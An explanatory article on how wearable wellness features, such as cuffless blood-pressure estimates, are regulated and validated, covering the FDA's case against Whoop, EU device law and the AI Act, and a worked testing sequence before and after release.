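A wellness product may still tell users that seeing a health professional could help. The message can't name a disease, call the reading abnormal, include a clinical threshold or recommend treatment, and the product can't send ongoing alerts to manage a condition. These limits keep a wellness feature from looking like a diagnosis, but they make its warnings vague. "Consider talking to a professional about your recent readings" gives the user much less to act on than "Check your blood pressure with a cuff this week".

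This FDA policy is hard to apply to language models. A company can check a fixed message once, but a chatbot writes new text in every conversation. If one answer in 1,000 suggests skipping a blood pressure pill, the product has guided treatment, even if the company states on the label that it does not. The company therefore has to test a large sample of answers against the FDA's conditions.

### The Whoop case

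In 2025, the wristband maker Whoop added a feature that estimates the wearer's blood pressure every day from heart rate and blood flow during sleep. The FDA met with the company twice in May, then issued a warning letter dated 14 July, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025). The agency called the feature an unauthorised medical device and gave three main reasons.

The agency argued that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so a disclaimer can't change its purpose. The feature also displayed readings on a green, yellow and orange gauge, which suggested a target range. The agency added that estimating blood pressure is "not a low-risk function". If a band reads too low for someone with high blood pressure, that person may feel reassured. A doctor who then measures a high value may wrongly attribute it to nerves at the clinic because the home readings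 look normal, which would delay treatment.

Whoop replied that such wellness features are "common in wearable technology", according to the law firm Duane Morris. In August, the company refused to disable the feature (Bloomberg Government, *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning*, 2025). Its view of wearables had some political support, as Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy had told a congressional committee a few weeks before the warning that all Americans should use them (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, *Blood Pressure Rising*, 2025).

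In *WHOOP, There It Is*, Karow (2026), a consultant to device companies, considers both the FDA's and Whoop's arguments weak. Karow notes that the FDA's reasoning would make a bathroom scale a medical device, since doctors use weight to diagnose obesity. But Whoop had advertised "medical-grade" insights and sold the feature in its top subscription tier, alongside features that the FDA had cleared as medical devices.

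The January policy largely settled the dispute in Whoop's favour. Its examples of acceptable products include an activity and recovery wristband that shows sleep, pulse rate and blood pressure, provided the company has validated the blood pressure values. Whoop stopped describing the feature as medical or clinical grade. It also moved the boundaries on its dial so that users wouldn't mistake them for clinical categories, a spokesperson told MedTech Dive. The FDA closed the case in a letter dated 17 June, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026).

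Neither letter contains a figure for the feature's accuracy. The FDA based its decision on Whoop's changes and the new policy, and limited it to the feature "as modified". A falsely low reading can cause the same harm as it could in 2025, so a buyer can use the closure to judge the agency's enforcement plans but not the size of the feature's errors.

### What European law asks

Whether European medical device law covers a product also depends on the purpose its maker intends. The law usually doesn't cover a band sold only for fitness, but it does cover software meant to diagnose, monitor or predict a disease. Its Rule 11 then sorts the software by risk. In class I, the lowest, a company can generally declare for itself that its software meets the rules. Software in higher classes needs an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to check devices.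 According to Baker McKenzie (2025), Rule 11 currently puts most medical software in the higher classes, including most apps that help patients manage their own condition.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would make class I the usual class for such software. In *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*, the law firm Gleiss Lutz doubts that this would work as intended. The draft still moves software to a higher class for several uses, and its wording is so broad that much of this software could end up there even when the situation isn't serious. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on the text before it becomes law.

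The EU's AI Act adds duties for companies with high-risk systems to use suitably representative data, look for bias and show an appropriate level of accuracy. It therefore addresses training data more directly than the US wellness policy does. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028. The Commission had also wanted to exempt medical devices from most of the Act, but Parliament and the Council rejected that in May, according to Gleiss Lutz. The Commission may still limit the Act's duties where device law protects people equally well.

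The AI Act treats a medical device as high-risk only if device law requires an outside assessment. So if the Commission's proposal moves an app to class I, both the notified body's check and the AI Act's rules on data and accuracy could stop applying to it.

Two other parts of the Act matter sooner. Since 2 August 2026, new chatbots have had to tell users that they are talking to an AI. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment also lets companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, even in systems that aren't high-risk. A company therefore has a legal way to use the data it needs to measure error by group, subject to safeguards.

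### The argument for light review

Supporters of light review argue that wellness outputs inform people without directing their treatment, that errors in them do little harm, and that review delays products that would help. If all three premises hold, checking each product before sale does more harm than good. The argument is convincing for a step counter, but each premise is weaker for a number that looks like a clinical measurement.

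#### Whether wellness outputs direct treatment

Karow reports that Marty Makary, FDA commissioner when the policy came out, said a product "simply providing information" doesn't need FDA regulation. The policy follows this idea by excluding outputs that guide medical decisions.

Users can base medical decisions on a number without being told what to do, particularly if they trust the number. In *Perspectives of people with diabetes on AI-integrated wearable devices*, 80.5% of respondents had moderate or great trust in the accuracy of wearables. In another survey, reported by EMARKETER, 61% of wearable owners were confident in diagnoses or treatments based on their device's heart data, but only 9% of healthcare providers found more than three-quarters of consumer wearable data useful.

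A wrong wearable reading could also change someone's treatment, because patients commonly discuss their data with doctors. More than half of US wearable owners have discussed their data with a healthcare provider, according to a survey of 8,000 adults covered by TechTarget. In a survey of 2,222 physicians in six countries, 23% said that patients ask for guidance on such data at least once a week (EMARKETER's *Patients want a human to read their wearable data*). Fierce Healthcare's *Doctors want wearable data but healthcare isn't ready for it* reports from the same survey that physicians typically act when patients ask them to review the data. These surveys don't measure how often a wrong reading has changed treatment.

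The FDA said people were using Whoop's feature to monitor their hypertension, and cited this as proof that disclaimers don't work. Karow objects that the agency gave no numbers, and asks what harm there is if the user's next step is a proper test. That second point works for worrying readings. In one study cited in *Key stakeholder views on atrial fibrillation screening*, 92% of consumers said they would take a device's diagnosis to a health professional. But the question didn't cover normal readings. Dunn told Martinez that, anecdotally, people often confirm abnormal readings with a cleared device and accept normal ones without a check. If so, users will catch many false alarms but few readings that are wrongly normal.

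#### Whether errors cost little

To decide whether a product is low risk, the FDA considers whether it is invasive, whether it is implanted and whether its technology could cause injury. All three criteria concern physical danger. In an example about exercise-tracking software, the FDA acknowledges that inaccuracy is a risk but decides that it doesn't threaten safety when the company makes no claims about disease. That is reasonable for an exercise log, but in its warning to Whoop, the FDA listed stroke, heart attack and kidney failure among the possible results of a falsely low blood pressure reading.

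Nobody has good data on how often such harm occurs. *Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring* examined 42 published reviews of wearables and found none that reported on adverse events. This could mean harm is rare or that researchers did not look for it. Harm from a missed case of high blood pressure is especially hard to trace, because a stroke may follow years later and nobody will connect it to the device.

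A small risk per person can still affect many people. Pew Research Center found that 37% of US adults, or roughly 100 million people, had a smartwatch in February 2026. Suppose a blood pressure feature has ten million users, and 5% of them have high blood pressure without knowing it. The feature shows a normal value to a fifth of those 500,000 people. If one in ten of these 100,000 people puts off a check as a result, 10,000 people go without a diagnosis they would have had. The same feature may lead other people to a diagnosis, so a company has to estimate both numbers.

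#### Whether review delays benefits

Review takes time and money. An evaluation of the EU's device rules found that they had delayed patients' access to devices (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Whoop's chief executive, Will Ahmed, argued that people should have access to science-backed information about their health (SGB Media). In a poll of 600 adults in and around New York, respondents said that wearable devices inspire healthier habits and follow-up appointments with doctors (Mount Sinai South Nassau, *The Truth About Wearable Devices*, 2025).

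Delaying a release deprives people only of the product's actual net benefit. If a feature would lead 2,000 people a month to a diagnosis and cause 500 others to miss one, a six-month delay would mean a net 9,000 fewer diagnoses. If the figures were reversed, the delay would prevent a net 9,000 missed diagnoses. A company can't tell which case it is in without testing. Review also hasn't kept such products off the market, since Apple and Aktiia both obtained FDA clearance for blood pressure features in 2025.

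This premise supports faster review much better than it supports less testing. Dunn and colleagues propose minimum validation standards for wellness devices that produce clinically relevant measurements, along with a clear notice when the FDA has not evaluated them. Companies that met a published standard could start selling without waiting for FDA approval. This is the best compromise available for clinical-looking numbers because it keeps most of the speed and replaces the undefined word "validated" with a requirement that outsiders can check. Step counts and sleep trends could stay under the present policy.

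### Frameworks for evaluating a system

Several groups have published frameworks that a company can use now. They cover different parts of the path from sensor to advice.

| Framework | What it checks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| V3+ | Sensor, algorithm, clinical meaning and use | How large an error is acceptable |
| STANDING Together | Who is in a health dataset and how it may be biased | Whether the finished product works |
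| INTERLIVE | Accuracy of activity and heart measures from wearables | Scores and advice |
| Consumer Technology Association standards | Accuracy of measures such as steps and heart rate | Scores and advice |
| WEAR-BOT | Whether a published wearable study is trustworthy | Products that nobody has studied |

V3+ comes from the Digital Medicine Society, a US non-profit, and has four parts. Verification checks that the sensor records the signal correctly, for example that it times a pulse to within a few milliseconds. Analytical validation checks that the algorithm turns the signal into the right quantity, such as a blood pressure that agrees with a cuff reading. Clinical validation checks that the quantity accurately reflects some aspect of the intended users' health. Usability validation, added later and marked by the plus sign, checks that these users can wear the device properly and understand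 the result.

A product can pass the test of any one of these parts and fail the next. A sensor may record a pulse wave perfectly, but an algorithm may then calculate the wrong blood pressure from it. A readiness score may summarise heart rate variability accurately but fail to predict how well someone will perform. Users may also read a correct score of 40 as a warning when it is normal for them.

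STANDING Together is an international project on bias in medical data. It recommends that dataset creators record who is in the data, who is missing, and how they defined the groups and labels. It also recommends that dataset users check whether the data suit their purpose and measure how performance differs between groups. SensorFM's published details meet only part of this standard because they omit results by age, sex and race.

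INTERLIVE and the Consumer Technology Association provide test procedures for particular measurements. They can recommend different statistics for the same device, as their rules for activity monitors show. A company should therefore choose its procedure before it sees the data. *The WEAR-BOT checklist* is a tool for judging published studies. Its developers believe that error thresholds should depend on how people will use a device, which supports a stricter limit for blood pressure than for steps.

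### A release sequence for an invented feature

No single framework covers everything from the company's claim to what users do with the advice, so the sequence below combines several and applies them to an invented feature. A company wants its wristband to estimate a user's average resting systolic blood pressure each week without a cuff. If the estimate is low enough, the wristband shows the message "Nothing unusual this week". Otherwise, it suggests talking to a health professional. The limits in the table are examples, and a company would have to justify its own.

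| Step | Failure it catches | Limit set in advance | Decision if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written claim and range | Promises beyond the evidence | Every sentence in the app and advertising fits the claim | Rewrite the text or narrow the claim |
| Data audit | Missing groups and unreliable labels | Cuff readings from 200 people in each age and skin-tone group | Recruit more people or narrow the claim |
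| Bench test | Faulty sensors and timing | 99% of artificial pulses timed to within 5 milliseconds | Repair |
| Group-by-group validation | Errors that an average hides | In every group, 95% confidence interval for the mean error within ±5 mmHg, SD below 8 mmHg | Repair and retest, or narrow the claim |
| End-to-end error test | Small errors that produce wrong advice | "Nothing unusual" for at most 5% of people whose true pressure is 140 | Change or withhold the message |
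| Silent running | Gaps and false prompts in daily life | Estimates for 80% of each group; false prompts to at most 2% of users a month | Repair or narrow the claim |
| Limited release | Harmful changes in behaviour | Cuff checks fall by less than 2 percentage points | Withhold the feature and revise it |

**Written claim and range.** The company writes that the band estimates weekly resting systolic pressure in adults aged 22 to 75 who are not pregnant and take no blood pressure medication. It then compares this claim with everything a buyer will see, including pictures. In *Experiences of Wheelchair Users With Spinal Cord Injury With Self-Tracking*, one man complained about exercise apps that display a wheelchair symbol but use calorie figures from able-bodied people. If he is right, the symbol implied that the apps' figures were valid for wheelchair users, which the data didn't support.

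In its data audit, the company finds that it has cuff readings from 6,000 people, but only 40 of them are over 65. If the errors have an SD of 8 mmHg, the company could estimate a group's mean error to within about 1.1 mmHg with 200 people, but only to within about 2.5 mmHg with 40. It lowers the upper age limit to 65 and starts recruiting older volunteers for a later version.

In the bench test, engineers strap the band to an artificial wrist that produces pulses of known size and timing. They weaken the signal to imitate dark skin and cold hands, then loosen the strap. The band passes with the weakened signal, but when the strap is loose, it marks many pulse peaks too late. Engineers add a check that discards recordings when the band moves against the skin. Narrowing the claimed range of use would not have helped, because every user sometimes wears a band loosely.

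**Group-by-group validation.** The company tests 150 new people in each of three skin-tone groups, with an error SD of 7.2 mmHg. In the darkest group, the mean error is +4.2 mmHg, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0 to 5.4. The feature fails because, although that mean is within the limit, the upper end of the interval exceeds it. Engineers change the light source and the algorithm, repeat the bench test and recruit another 150 people with dark skin. They can't reuse the first group, because they adjusted the algorithm to suit those people. The new mean error is +1.8 mmHg, with an interval from 0.6 to 3.0, and the feature passes. The company also repeats the test in the other two groups, since the change could have made their readings worse.

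Requiring a pass in every group also makes it harder for a good product to pass overall. If a sound feature has a 95% chance of passing each of 12 independent checks, it has only a 54% chance of passing them all. To have a 90% chance of passing them all, it needs more than a 99% chance on each. The company should recruit enough people to achieve that instead of loosening the limits.

**End-to-end error test.** The app was going to display "Nothing unusual this week" for any estimate below 130 mmHg. With an error SD of 7.2 mmHg and a mean error of zero, about 8% of people with a true pressure of 140 would get this message. Lowering the cut-off to 127 reduces that share to about 3.5%, which meets the limit. It also reduces the share of people with a true pressure of 120 who get the message, from 92% to 83%. If a language model writes the message, the company also runs the fit tests described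 earlier.

In a silent trial, volunteers wear the band for a month while it records its estimates without displaying them, and they take cuff readings at home. The band produces weekly estimates for 91% of people who work during the day but only 62% of those who work at night, because it checks for rest between midnight and six. Engineers change it to check for rest at any hour, and the company repeats the trial. Among 2,000 volunteers with normal cuff readings, 20 would have received a false prompt (1%, with a confidence interval from about 0.6% to 1.5%). Before the trial starts, the company also needs a plan for contacting anyone whose cuff readings are dangerously high.

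**Limited release.** The company randomly gives the feature to 10,000 of 20,000 willing users and asks all 20,000 three months later whether they have had a cuff check. If about 30% of each group have had one, the measured difference between the groups is accurate to within about 1.3 percentage points. A measured drop of 0.4 points would pass, because the data would rule out a drop of more than 1.7 points. This is the only step that can show whether the feature discourages people from getting a proper measurement.

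When a feature fails at any step, the company should repair it if engineers know the cause and can fix it. The company can narrow the claim if the failure affects only people or conditions the software can recognise, such as an age group. Otherwise, it should withhold the feature. After a repair, testing restarts at the earliest step the change could affect.

If the company writes down the limits before testing, it can't choose them to fit the results. It also has to report every attempt, not just the one that passed.

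### Who should check the results

The company's engineers know the product best and can run the data audit and the bench test cheaply. But they also want to release it, and they could make the result look better through their choices of which recordings to discard. An outside laboratory should therefore run the group-by-group validation, hold the data until the validation ends and apply the limits the company set. Paying the laboratory also creates a conflict of interest, but a contract that guarantees publication reduces it.

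Outside review also needs people who understand how the product will be used. Doctors can judge which errors would change treatment, and they have reason to take part. In the six-country survey of physicians, concerns about accuracy, false alerts, liability and extra work affected how respondents used wearable data, according to the American Medical Association's *What doctors want patients to know about health wearables*. People from groups that sensors often serve badly can point out problems that the tests leave out, as the wheelchair user did with calorie figures.

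### What makers publish

A feature's legal category largely determines what outsiders can learn about it. Apple sought clearance for its hypertension notification, so there is a public FDA summary of its sensitivity, specificity and results by group. Google published a trial of its blood pressure system in a journal. A company that sells a wellness feature doesn't have to publish anything, even if the FDA's policy requires it to validate the values.

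A useful public report would fit on two pages. It would give the company's claim, the exact device and software version, the number of people in each group, the reference method, the mean error and limits of agreement by group, and the share of people who got no estimate. It would also list failed tests and what the company changed afterwards. None of this reveals how the algorithm works, so protecting trade secrets is a poor reason to withhold it.

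### When an update requires retesting

Companies update software far more often than they run trials, and the law gives them little guidance on when to test again. The FDA's decision on Whoop does not cover future changes to the feature. In Europe, a system already on sale in August 2028 will have to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties only if its design changes substantially after that date. The law firm COBALT says the regulation doesn't define a substantial change. The rule gives companies a reason to release before the deadline and to describe later changes as minor.

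A company can set its own rule based on what changed.

| Change | Where testing restarts |
|---|---|
| New users or a new purpose | Written claim |
| New training data | Data audit |
| New light source, strap or sensor | Bench test |
| New algorithm | Group-by-group validation |
| New language model or message | End-to-end error test |

For a small change to an algorithm, the company can first run the old and new versions on stored recordings. It might require a new trial if the average estimate shifts by more than 1 mmHg in any group. The company should compare each new version with the last one that went through a full trial, not with the previous update. Otherwise, five updates that each raise the estimate by 0.8 mmHg would all pass, even though together they would raise it by 4 mmHg.

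The company also has to test updates on old hardware. According to Rock Health's *What’s your score?*, 48% of wearable owners still use their first device. An algorithm tuned to the newest sensor may therefore run mostly on older ones.

### Why monitoring after release is not enough

Monitoring after release can't replace testing before it, though some companies may prefer to release early and fix problems in updates. The company receives estimates from its users without reference measurements to check them against. If a band reads 8 mmHg too low for one group, the data look like those of a healthier group. Monitoring is still useful because it can reveal rare faults, drift and new kinds of users that no trial of a few thousand people would include.

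Complaints don't fill this gap, because people mostly check results that worry them. Suppose a feature misses 4,000 people with high blood pressure and sends false prompts to 3,000 people without it. Half of those who get a false prompt check it with a cuff and tell the company, so it receives 1,500 reports. Only 2% of the people the feature missed find out and complain, which adds 80 more. The company would hear about roughly 19 false prompts for every missed case, although missed cases are more common. If it responded by making the feature less sensitive, the feature would miss even more people.

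To monitor a feature properly, a company has to keep collecting reference measurements after release, for example by sending blood pressure cuffs to a random sample of users in each group every few months. That costs money, and under the US wellness policy a company doesn't have to do it or report the injuries it learns of. By the time a pattern emerges, people have already acted on the wrong readings and may have delayed treatment by months, which an update can't undo.
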